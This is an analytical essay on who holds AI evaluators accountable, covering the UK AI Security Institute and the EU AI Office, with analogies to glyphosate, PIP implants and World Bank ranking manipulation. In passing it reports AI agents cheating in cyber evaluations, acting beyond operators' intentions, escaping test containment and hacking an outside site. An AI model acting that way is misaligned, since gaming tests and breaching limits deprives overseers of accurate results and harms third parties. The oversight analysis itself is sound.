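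The warning also suited the government's plans. Burnham used it to introduce four principles for controlling AI, ahead of Britain's presidency of the G20, and told the committee that his intervention had come partly from AISI. This is good evidence that the institute can give a Prime Minister a frightening warning, but not that it could publish one he wanted to keep quiet. Neither of the passages he read out criticises a particular company or a government decision.

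The same announcement gave AISI a larger role. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham offered its expertise to companies for independent evaluations. The Budget put another £500 million into a group of programmes that includes testing frontier models, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. An institute that grows when ministers are worried has some incentive to overstate danger, but it also has an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. These incentives won't necessarily cancel out. AISI could warn of serious danger from AI in general without antagonising any particular company, and still assess each company's latest model leniently.

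### Conflicts of interest

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He told the Times that he sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. The Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale probably cost him a fortune. Selling a stake is one of the most convincing ways to deal with a financial conflict. But the article doesn't say when he sold, or whether he stayed out of decisions about Anthropic until then.

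Everyone else is mostly covered by civil service rules. Officials must declare interests that could conflict with their work, and their managers decide what to do about them. When officials leave, the business appointment rules may require them to get permission for a new job. The government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying former colleagues. Below the senior civil service, officials generally need to apply for permission only if the job raises a particular problem, such as past dealings with the new employer. A tester who had spent a year on OpenAI's models before joining the company would clearly have had such dealings.

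How much the public can see depends heavily on rank. For example, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that Sunak, the former Prime Minister who created AISI, had met Anthropic once while in office, at a roundtable in May 2023, and might have come across the company at larger events. The government's advisers found no suggestion that he had taken any decision in expectation of the job. The roundtable seems to be the Downing Street meeting to which the Times traces AISI's origins.

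Departments also publish some decisions about senior officials, but the people who write the prompts and grade the answers are probably too junior to be covered. AISI does not appear to publish a list of its testers' former employers or shareholdings, or to say when it has taken someone off a test because of either. It employs former OpenAI and Google staff, and such companies often pay staff partly in shares. A developer that suspected a tester of favouring a former employer would have trouble finding out whether the tester still owned shares in it.

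The most likely conflict of interest may come from a tester's next job. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some of them called a "tour of duty". That is admirable, but it is temporary, and someone who hopes to join a developer in two years has a reason not to annoy it. The developer may equally want to hire whoever found the most flaws. Banning moves to developers would make it much harder for AISI to recruit. Publishing the moves, with their dates and the models each person had tested, would deter fewer recruits and let outsiders look for a pattern.

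Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a job that included work on economic growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Her two roles gave AISI's testers direct access to the Prime Minister, but she was also helping to run tests on companies while advising a government that wanted their investment.

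MPs have pressed harder on a related case at ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the minister whether any conflict was too serious to manage by having someone step out of the room. AISI would need an answer to that too, because a chair or chief technologist who steps aside from every decision about a leading developer can't do much of the job.

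### The incident in AISI's own testing

On 7 September 2026 the AI minister told the Commons about several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Narayan (2026, *Artificial intelligence update*) said the reports had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and "the AI Security Institute itself". In each case the operators gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its surroundings, and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision, and the agent acted in ways nobody had anticipated.

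AISI had disclosed the cheating in its cyber evaluations in July, and by early August eWeek was citing AISI's account of agents' conduct as a reason for the new urgency about legislation. Nothing seems to have forced AISI to make these disclosures, and on 4 September Onwurah was still asking the minister what reporting requirements existed for such incidents.

However, this was a fairly easy test of self-reporting. OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so AISI was not the only organisation to have had an embarrassing incident. Such an incident also strengthens the case for giving testers more money. It would have been harder for AISI to admit that it had told the public a model was safer than it was.

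Cheating tends to make a model look more capable than it is, so it doesn't provide that test. AISI came closer in another paper from July by warning that developers and policymakers risk underestimating models if they rely on low-budget evaluations (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The warning presumably applies to some of AISI's own earlier results, but it is a general caution about method, so readers have to work out for themselves which older reports were too reassuring.

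Narayan described the incidents together, which makes it hard to judge how well AISI handled its own. A proper account would give the date, the model, when AISI told the developer and the minister, whether the agent reached any outside system, and whether AISI changed any scores afterwards. An aviation authority would expect that much from an airline after a near miss, but no comparable body investigates AISI, so it decides for itself what counts as an incident and how much to disclose.

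### The committee's letter and report

On the day of Narayan's statement, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI eventually offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. He asked for an answer by 15 September and copied the letter to the minister.

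AISI may just have been disorganised. Parliament doesn't normally sit in August, which accounts for part of the delay, and there is no evidence that anyone was trying to avoid questions. The letter seems to have worked, although the meeting might have happened anyway. AISI appeared on 13 October alongside senior officials, after panels of former employees and company representatives, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee had changed its name along with the department it oversees. Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government still hadn't decided how or when to act.

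A committee that needs two months and a public rebuke to get a meeting is not well placed to audit a test. It can demand documents, but if ministers refuse, it must ask the whole House, where the government usually has a majority, to enforce the demand. Its members would also need technical help to find a fault in thousands of transcripts.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It praised AISI's work as "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in the British system, including no power to obtain models or halt their release, no mandatory incident reporting, weak protection for whistleblowers, and no independent verification of safety claims. The committee stressed that AISI "is not a regulator" and added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's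 own.

That last gap matters for an evaluator's honesty as well as its influence. If AISI found a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer could release it anyway, so softening the finding might change very little. If a regulator could block a release based on AISI's results, developers would have far more reason to lobby the testers, and a mistake in either direction would do more harm.

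One reason to keep the regulator separate from AISI is that AISI's testers get much of their information because developers see them as helpful colleagues, which would be hard to sustain if the same people could stop a launch. A separate regulator could also demand AISI's raw results and ask a second team to check them, which no outside body routinely does now. But it would need its own technical staff, and AISI already struggles to compete with what companies pay. Without that staff, the regulator would probably adopt AISI's findings, including any errors.

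In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Burnham's four principles also include independent verification by experts, who might work inside the companies. When Burnham presented the principles, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne asked what the companies had said about accepting them. Burnham said he had spoken to Anthropic and others and that even the companies were becoming worried, but he didn't say any had agreed.

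All of this verification is aimed at developers. None of the committee's ten gaps is explicitly about who checks AISI, although the one on whistleblowers could easily cover AISI's own staff.

### Judicial review and the other routes

Someone who thinks AISI has understated a risk, or favoured a developer, has four main ways to pursue it outside Parliament.

| Route | Can it detect a fault? | Who can complain? | Access to raw results | Correction | Consequence |
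| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judicial review | Rarely | Anyone with a "sufficient interest" | Some, if relevant to the case | A court can set a decision aside | Legal costs and publicity |
| Freedom of information | Yes, if the records come out | Anyone | The Information Commissioner can read them | None | Contempt of court for defying an order to disclose |
| National Audit Office | Yes, if it chooses to look | Anyone can write in, but it need not act | Yes | It can recommend one | Questioning by MPs |
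| Parliamentary Ombudsman | No | People and companies that suffered an injustice, through an MP | Yes | It can recommend one | A critical report to Parliament |

Judicial review is the only one of these mechanisms that could overturn a decision. English courts are more generous than American ones about who may sue, and more willing to review official reports that bind nobody. But judges ask whether a decision was lawful, rational and fairly made, not whether it was right, and they defer heavily to scientists. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016), a judge had found limits on salmon fishing irrational, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding because the judge had not deferred enough to the agency's scientific assessment. (The fisherman still won, because imposing the limits without compensation breached his property rights.) Judges would probably defer similarly to AISI's choice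 of token budget.

Timing is another obstacle, because claimants must act promptly, and within three months unless the court extends the limit, while a missing test result might come to light years later. A developer that felt AISI had tested its rival more gently would know sooner, but it would still have to show that the difference was unlawful. AISI could reply that companies volunteer for its tests and have no right to any particular one.

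Freedom of information is the cheapest route, and AISI is covered as part of a department. Officials should normally answer within 20 working days, but they can use many exemptions to withhold information. These protect commercial secrets, policy advice, national security and unfinished research that the government plans to publish. Another protects international relations, which might cover AISI's joint tests with CAISI. The broadest covers any information that was supplied by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, or relates to it, and officials can use this exemption without weighing the public interest. AISI works closely with GCHQ's cyber security arm, so the exemption could cover many of the results people most want to see. If the department refuses a request, the Information Commissioner can read most of the disputed records and order their release, but can't judge whether a test was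 any good.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, looks better suited to investigating favouritism. It has a legal right to the documents it needs and can start an inquiry without a complaint. It can examine how well a department carried out a policy, though not the merits of the policy itself. Its auditors could compare the hours, token budgets and access terms that AISI gave each developer and report any unexplained differences. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee could question the department's top official about them. The auditors would need outside experts to judge whether a difference had affected the results.

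The Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates injustice caused by bad administration and can demand papers and witnesses much as the High Court can. If AISI had issued the incomplete report in the earlier hospital example, a private hospital could complain through its MP, but an NHS hospital couldn't, because the law bars public bodies from complaining. The private hospital would have to show that it had suffered from bad administration and not just from a scientific judgement that turned out badly. Even if the Ombudsman upheld the complaint, the government could refuse the recommended remedy. In December 2024 ministers declined to pay the compensation that the Ombudsman had recommended for women whom the state had told too late about changes to their pension age.

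For a grave enough failure, ministers could set up a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The Grenfell Tower inquiry, which they set up only after the fire had killed 72 people, exposed serious faults in British fire testing.

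## Review of evaluators under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies on two kinds of evaluator. The European Commission's AI Office examines general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Notified bodies, which are mostly private companies, certify some high-risk products, such as medical devices that use AI, before they are sold. An authority can withdraw a notified body's status for poor work, but nobody has that power over the AI Office. Anyone who thinks the office has understated a risk has to rely on its scientific advisers, the European Ombudsman or the EU courts.

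### How the AI Office evaluates a model

The AI Office normally starts by asking a developer for documents. It can then test the model if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger from the most advanced models that could spread widely across the EU. Before testing, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

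The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. If testers understate the risk because they used too small a token budget, the Commission could lack grounds to act. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish its evaluations, so outsiders might never learn that it had tested the model.

The office doesn't seem to have tested any leading model under these powers yet. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted. In early December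 a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. (ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in September, but it is a separate body.)

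Outsiders can't easily tell whether the office has treated developers alike. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the August requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models. The office may have had good reason to begin informally with companies already talking to it. But informal talks leave less of a public record, and a smaller company that received a formal demand couldn't check what its larger rivals had been asked.

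### The scientific panel's alerts

The scientific panel is the closest thing in the Act to an outside check on the AI Office's judgement. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). According to MLex, the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The panel existed for only the last two months of that period.

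The panel can send the office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or meets the criteria for systemic risk and so should face stricter rules (*Article 90*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a point of contact at the developer (ai-act-law.eu).

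*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Any panel member can start preparing an alert, but a majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, test the model or order measures. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the panel answers. If the office decides to act, it must inform the Board and take advice from three panel members. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The Commission must answer an alert, but it doesn't have to investigate, and the regulation does not expressly require it to explain why it closed one.

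Suppose the AI Office tested a model and left the most alarming results out of its evaluation. The scientific panel could issue an alert about the model, but it would need evidence. If 20 of its 60 members agree, the panel can ask the office to obtain documents from the developer. The office can refuse but must give reasons. Even if it agrees, only the three members working on the task can read the documents. The procedure gives the panel no right to the office's own test records. An expert the office had hired to help with the test might know about the missing results but would be bound by confidentiality. If the panel issued an alert anyway, the office would judge it, even though it contradicted the office's own evaluation.

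No alert seems to be public. At the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, members discussed what their first work should cover, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had also contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, including one about every instance in which a model had escaped containment. The panel could have sent an alert that wasn't published. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but the rules don't make clear whether an alert counts as an opinion or a recommendation.

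### Conflicts of interest on the panel

Panel members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their two-year term. The European Commission's (2025) call for experts extended this ban back to the date of application. Members must also declare any other interest that people might reasonably think compromises them, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules and can keep members off particular tasks.

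The Commission's original draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the final version requires only independence from developers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). An expert can therefore hold shares in a developer if they declare them and the Commission accepts it. Someone could also leave a developer shortly before applying and return when their term ends.

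Contracts with an expert's employer are harder to classify because the ban covers the expert's own contracts and doesn't mention their employer's. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, a member named in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. Apollo's work is not evidence that Hobbhahn is biased, and a panel without anyone who had tested a leading model would be of little use. But the Commission would have good reason to keep an expert off a task about their employer's client.

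The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, doubted that the Commission could manage such conflicts. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics, and warned that developers could get decisions overturned if the panel wasn't objectively impartial, as a drug company had just done. In that case, *D & A Pharma* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal to authorise a drug because an expert who advised on it had been involved with a rival product. A developer would use this argument only against experts it thinks are hostile.

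The office is also considering how to vet outside testers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a developer with access like an employee's. It asked when a developer should be able to redact the evaluators' reports and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them, but not who should check the AI Office.

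### The glyphosate studies

If the AI Office had written the incomplete report that the hospitals relied on, they would first ask for the test records. Any EU citizen, resident or registered organisation can request documents from the Commission, which should answer within 15 working days or, exceptionally, 30. If it refuses, the hospitals can ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the Ombudsman or sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts.

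The Commission can withhold documents to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires their release. It must withhold them, without weighing the public interest, if disclosure would undermine public security. This could prevent the release of most records of tests on hacking or biological weapons.

*Hautala v. EFSA* (2019) shows what such a request can achieve. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency called it a probable carcinogen. EFSA had relied partly on unpublished studies from manufacturers. When four members of the European Parliament asked for these studies, EFSA released the raw data but withheld the sections on methods and experimental conditions and the discussion of the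 results, citing the companies' commercial interests. The equivalent for an AI test would be publishing the scores without the prompts or token budgets.

The General Court annulled the refusal, mainly because of a rule that the public interest automatically outweighs commercial interests when information "relates to emissions into the environment". The court read this to include information about the effects of emissions, and farmers release glyphosate into the environment when they spray it.

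Someone seeking AI test results could seldom use that rule. For example, a model that helps an attacker break into a hospital network emits nothing into the environment, so a hospital that wanted the model's test results would have to persuade the Commission or a judge that disclosure mattered more than the developer's secrets. Courts have also let the Commission presume that whole files from competition investigations are confidential, and the Commission could ask for the same treatment under the AI Act.

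The members of the European Parliament won their case two years after EFSA's final refusal and 15 months after the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate. The judges didn't rule on whether EFSA was right about glyphosate's cancer risk. The longer-term effect was larger. In 2019 the EU changed the law so that EFSA publishes most company studies early in its assessments, without waiting for a request. A similar rule for AI evaluations could require the office to publish its methods and results once a model was on sale, with dangerous details removed.

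### The Ombudsman and the courts

The European Ombudsman investigates bad administration by EU institutions. Complaining is free, and complainants don't have to show they were harmed, but they must first raise the problem with the institution. The Ombudsman can read the Commission's files, including confidential ones, and question its officials. The Ombudsman is therefore the only outside investigator here who could realistically compare the AI Office's drafts with its final report for an ordinary complainant.

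The Ombudsman would probably not rule on whether the testers had used a large enough token budget, because that is a scientific question. Complaints about process are more likely to succeed. For example, the Ombudsman could ask why the office had dropped a result without explanation, or why it had given one developer six weeks to comment and another six days. The Commission has to reply to the Ombudsman's recommendations but can reject them. If it does, the Ombudsman can report to the European Parliament.

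A court could order more, but few outsiders can get a case heard. An applicant usually has two months to bring an action for annulment, which is a request for the EU courts to strike down an official act. The act must have legal effects, and a reassuring report has none. A decision to close an alert might qualify, but a person or company it isn't addressed to normally has to show "direct and individual concern". In *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), a German importer of clementines failed this test because anyone could import clementines. Hospitals that used an AI report would fail for much the same reason, since any hospital could have used it.

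An outsider can also sue the Commission for failing to act. They must first call on it to act and then wait two months. If the Commission answers, even with a refusal, that usually ends both the failure to act and the case. If it doesn't answer, the outsider must show that the Commission had a duty to take a decision concerning them. Under the Act, the AI Office "may" evaluate a model, so such a duty would be hard to show.

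A member state or the European Parliament can seek annulment of a decision without showing that the decision affected it in particular. The Act lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain about that model's developer, and Mätzler noted that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a separate one for whistleblowers. Both tools are for reporting developers. A tester inside the AI Office who saw a result being suppressed would instead use the EU's staff rules, which protect officials who report serious wrongdoing to their superiors or the EU's anti-fraud office, and in some circumstances to the Ombudsman or Parliament.

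The hospitals could try suing for damages in the EU courts, which would at least consider a claim for misrepresentation. American law bars such claims against the federal government. The hospitals would have to prove that the office had committed a serious breach of a rule meant to protect people like them, and that the breach caused their loss, though the attacker who broke into their network would be the more obvious cause.

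### A developer's appeal against a fine

A developer has none of these difficulties. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the decision is addressed to the company, so the company can challenge it directly in the General Court and later appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

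The company can challenge the test itself. Judges allow the Commission some discretion on technical questions, but they check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. They can also substitute their own judgement on the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it. Before ordering measures, the office can hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company may settle the matter by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding.

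An evaluation that is too lenient probably leads to no decision that anyone could challenge, so officials who want to avoid years of litigation have a reason to choose the milder reading when the evidence is uncertain. A fine of that size still needs a proper appeal, but the Act has no comparable check on leniency.

### Notified bodies and high-risk systems

A notified body decides whether a product meets the legal requirements, and a product that needs its certificate can't lawfully go on sale without it. Many high-risk AI systems don't need one. Developers of software for hiring or credit scoring, for example, can assess their own systems. Outside certification is mainly required for products that already needed it under other laws, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems, especially where the developer hasn't fully applied official technical standards.

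The EU has postponed most of these rules. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules on notified bodies | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
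| AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay in applying the high-risk rules to late technical standards and the slow creation of national certification systems. No developer has to obtain a certificate under those rules yet, so nobody knows how well the procedures for challenging a certificate will work.

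The EU AI Act's rules for notified bodies, which certify high-risk AI systems, are fairly strong on paper. A notified body must be independent of the developer it assesses, that developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its staff can't help design or market high-risk AI systems, and it can't sell advice that would compromise its judgement. It must carry liability insurance unless the state assumes liability. However, the developer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a lenient certifier may attract more customers.

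The Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including decisions to issue certificates. Developers that are refused a certificate will use it, but it is less clear whether a patient or a rival company can appeal against a certificate that was granted. The Commission's 2021 draft would have opened appeals to parties with a "legitimate interest", but the final text does not say who can appeal, who hears the case or how long it takes. Member states and the notified bodies will have to decide those details.

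Anyone can send evidence of poor work to the national authority that authorised the notified body. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the body no longer meets the requirements or isn't doing its job, it must investigate without delay. It can demand all the relevant documents, including the developer's, and must let the body respond. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's status. It must also check the effect on existing certificates and order the body to suspend or withdraw any the body should not have issued.

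A national authority may hesitate to act against a certifier, or "notified body", that employs many people in its country. The Commission can therefore itself investigate doubts about a notified body's competence and ask the member state to act. If the member state does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's status.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Some 400,000 women worldwide may have received its implants. The notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined the implants or PIP's business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

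Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checks on PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under EU law to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations.

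The court also held that the rules existed to protect patients, but that this didn't automatically make a careless certifier liable to them. National law would decide liability, as long as it didn't make claims practically impossible. Schmitt then lost in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice found no warning signs that TÜV Rheinland should have followed up.

Later claimants did better. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court held that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients under German law, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts. French courts disagreed with one another for years before an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. Patients with the same implants, certified by the same company, could therefore get different results depending on where they sued and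 what evidence they had.

Courts haven't decided whether the *Schmitt* ruling applies to AI certifiers, who have stronger powers under the AI Act than medical device certifiers had under the old rules. AI certifiers can get a developer's training and test data and, if other methods aren't enough, the model itself. They must also carry out periodic audits. After the scandal, the EU required surprise audits of medical device makers, but the AI Act doesn't expressly require them for AI developers.

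If courts follow *Schmitt*, a written warning could greatly strengthen the case of a patient harmed afterwards against a notified body. For example, a hospital that found a certified diagnostic system missing tumours could send its evidence to the notified body as well as to the manufacturer. The notified body could then no longer say that it had no reason to investigate.

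## The World Bank's altered country rankings

The World Bank had a conflict of interest similar to that of notified bodies, which take fees from the companies they assess. Governments own the Bank, and some also paid it for advice on raising their scores in its annual *Doing Business* report. The report compared 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. Politicians campaigned on the results, and the Bank cited them as a basis for $15.5 billion of lending, according to a review of the report's methods, also titled *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021). In the 2018 and 2020 editions of the report, staff changed the data for four countries under pressure from managers.

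### How the scores worked

Each year the Doing Business team sent questionnaires to lawyers, accountants and officials in every country, with questions about an imaginary company, such as how many days the company would need to register. Staff turned the answers into 41 indicators on ten topics and gave each topic a score out of 100. They ranked countries by overall score, which was the average of the ten topic scores.

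The averaging was simple, but the inputs required judgement. In a typical country, about seven experts answered for each topic, though some topics had only one or two. Staff settled the final entries in discussion with the experts, using input from governments and Bank managers.

Small judgements could noticeably change a country's score. The credit topic, for example, added an index of lenders' and borrowers' legal rights, marked out of 12, to an index of credit information, marked out of 8. One extra point for legal rights therefore raised the topic's score by 5 points out of 100 and the country's overall score by half a point.

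Three team members were supposed to check each entry before the draft went round the Bank for comment. The weakest stage came after that, when they could still change the data. According to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), staff made 112 late changes across three editions without documented approval from their managers. Eleven people could unlock a country's data, and the system did not alert those managers or record the unlocking.

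### China in the 2018 edition

In 2017 the Bank was asking its members for more capital, and China was worried about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. Chinese officials had been complaining since May that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The October draft put China lower, at 85th, because countries ranked close to it had improved more.

Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), from WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired, give the most detailed account in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They did not accuse the Chinese officials of doing anything improper. On 16 October a manager approved the Doing Business report for printing with China at 85th. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China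 to 70th.

Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the idea for political reasons on 18 October. A manager suggested counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of the usual weighted average, and Georgieva asked for a simulation. But the same rule would also have raised the ranks of comparable countries. The senior director responsible for the report then recommended publishing the real figures with an explanation.

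The team leaders instead worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was advising Georgieva. They looked for entries that were open to "reasonable question" and would do the "least damage" to other data if changed. They settled on three, covering business registration, legal rights in lending, and taxes. One change gave China more credit for a secured-loans law whose effect experts had disagreed about. Together the changes put China at 78th, the same rank as the year before.

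An expert who checked only the entry on secured loans might have found it reasonable. The fault was that the Bank chose it for its effect on China's rank. An AI evaluator could do much the same by testing a model with several defensible token budgets and publishing only the most convenient score.

### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

In August 2019 a draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who by then ran the research department that produced the report, told the team to move Jordan out of first place. One manager recalled him saying that nobody would believe the result because Jordan was in economic and social difficulty. A staff member went to Jordan and found that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

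World Bank staff gave Saudi Arabia one more point for legal rights and reduced the recorded time companies needed to deal with its new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so they changed its figure as well. In the published tables, Saudi Arabia's score rose by 7.8 points and Jordan's by 7.7. The legal rights change added half a point to Saudi Arabia's score, which was enough to decide which country ranked first for improvement.

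Machen and colleagues thought Djankov had probably wanted to reward Saudi Arabia, which was spending heavily on the Bank's advice. Djankov had also predicted in a speech there that the advice would bring large gains in the rankings.

Azerbaijan fell in the rankings because Djankov suspected its government of influencing the experts who supplied its data. The team checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he had them leave out three, which according to Report.az's *World Bank* concerned electricity connections, contract enforcement and foreign trade. After learning that a new method of scoring minority shareholder protection would lower Azerbaijan's score, Djankov also introduced it ahead of schedule. Managers later defended the method as technically sound but admitted they had not consulted enough people.

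His suspicion may have had some basis. Staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed experts on how to answer. But the team had no written rule for handling such suspicions, so the decision depended on one manager's opinion of one government.

The Bank published corrected results in December 2020. Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* gives the ranks before and after:

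| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank | Other effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 | Score fell from 65.3 to 64.5 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 | No longer the top improver |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 | Score fell slightly |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 | Score rose from 76.7 to 78.5, and it joined the ten top improvers |

ANI reported that the Bank calculated China's corrected rank by keeping every other country's published data fixed. A difference of 0.8 points in China's score changed its rank by seven places.

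### What each investigation could see

The altered China figures had been in print for more than two and a half years before staff reported them. In April 2020, after anonymous comments in a staff survey, the acting chief economist asked the team to report any pressure it had faced. Eight people came forward in June, and all of them later told the Bank's internal auditors that they had manipulated data themselves.

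Staff had waited until Djankov left the Bank to come forward. They told WilmerHale that he had claimed to have contacts in the ethics office and had said he would find out who complained about him. Some were on short contracts and could have lost their right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) announced on 27 August that the *Doing Business* report would be paused and reviews would follow.

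Managers in the research department first examined the late changes in five editions and recalculated the affected results. They had the old and new entries, so they could see exactly what to restore. In their published review, they did not say who had ordered the changes or why.

The internal auditors verified that review separately and examined the controls on data. No outside firm seems to have done this part. The auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine reported pressure to manipulate data, including the eight who had complied. Nine of the 112 late changes lacked an adequate written reason, and these were the same nine changes that staff had reported, which is good evidence that the staff were telling the truth. Five of the nine had passed the normal three-person check, so the check gave little protection when superiors ordered a change. The auditors' terms of reference for the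 controls review excluded checking the accuracy of the rankings or examining governments' dealings with the team.

WilmerHale began work in January 2021. Its lawyers collected about five million documents, read the 80,000 that looked most relevant, and interviewed more than three dozen current and former staff. Djankov said he had been in London for most of the weeks before the 2018 edition came out, but the lawyers had door records showing he was at the Bank's offices in Washington.

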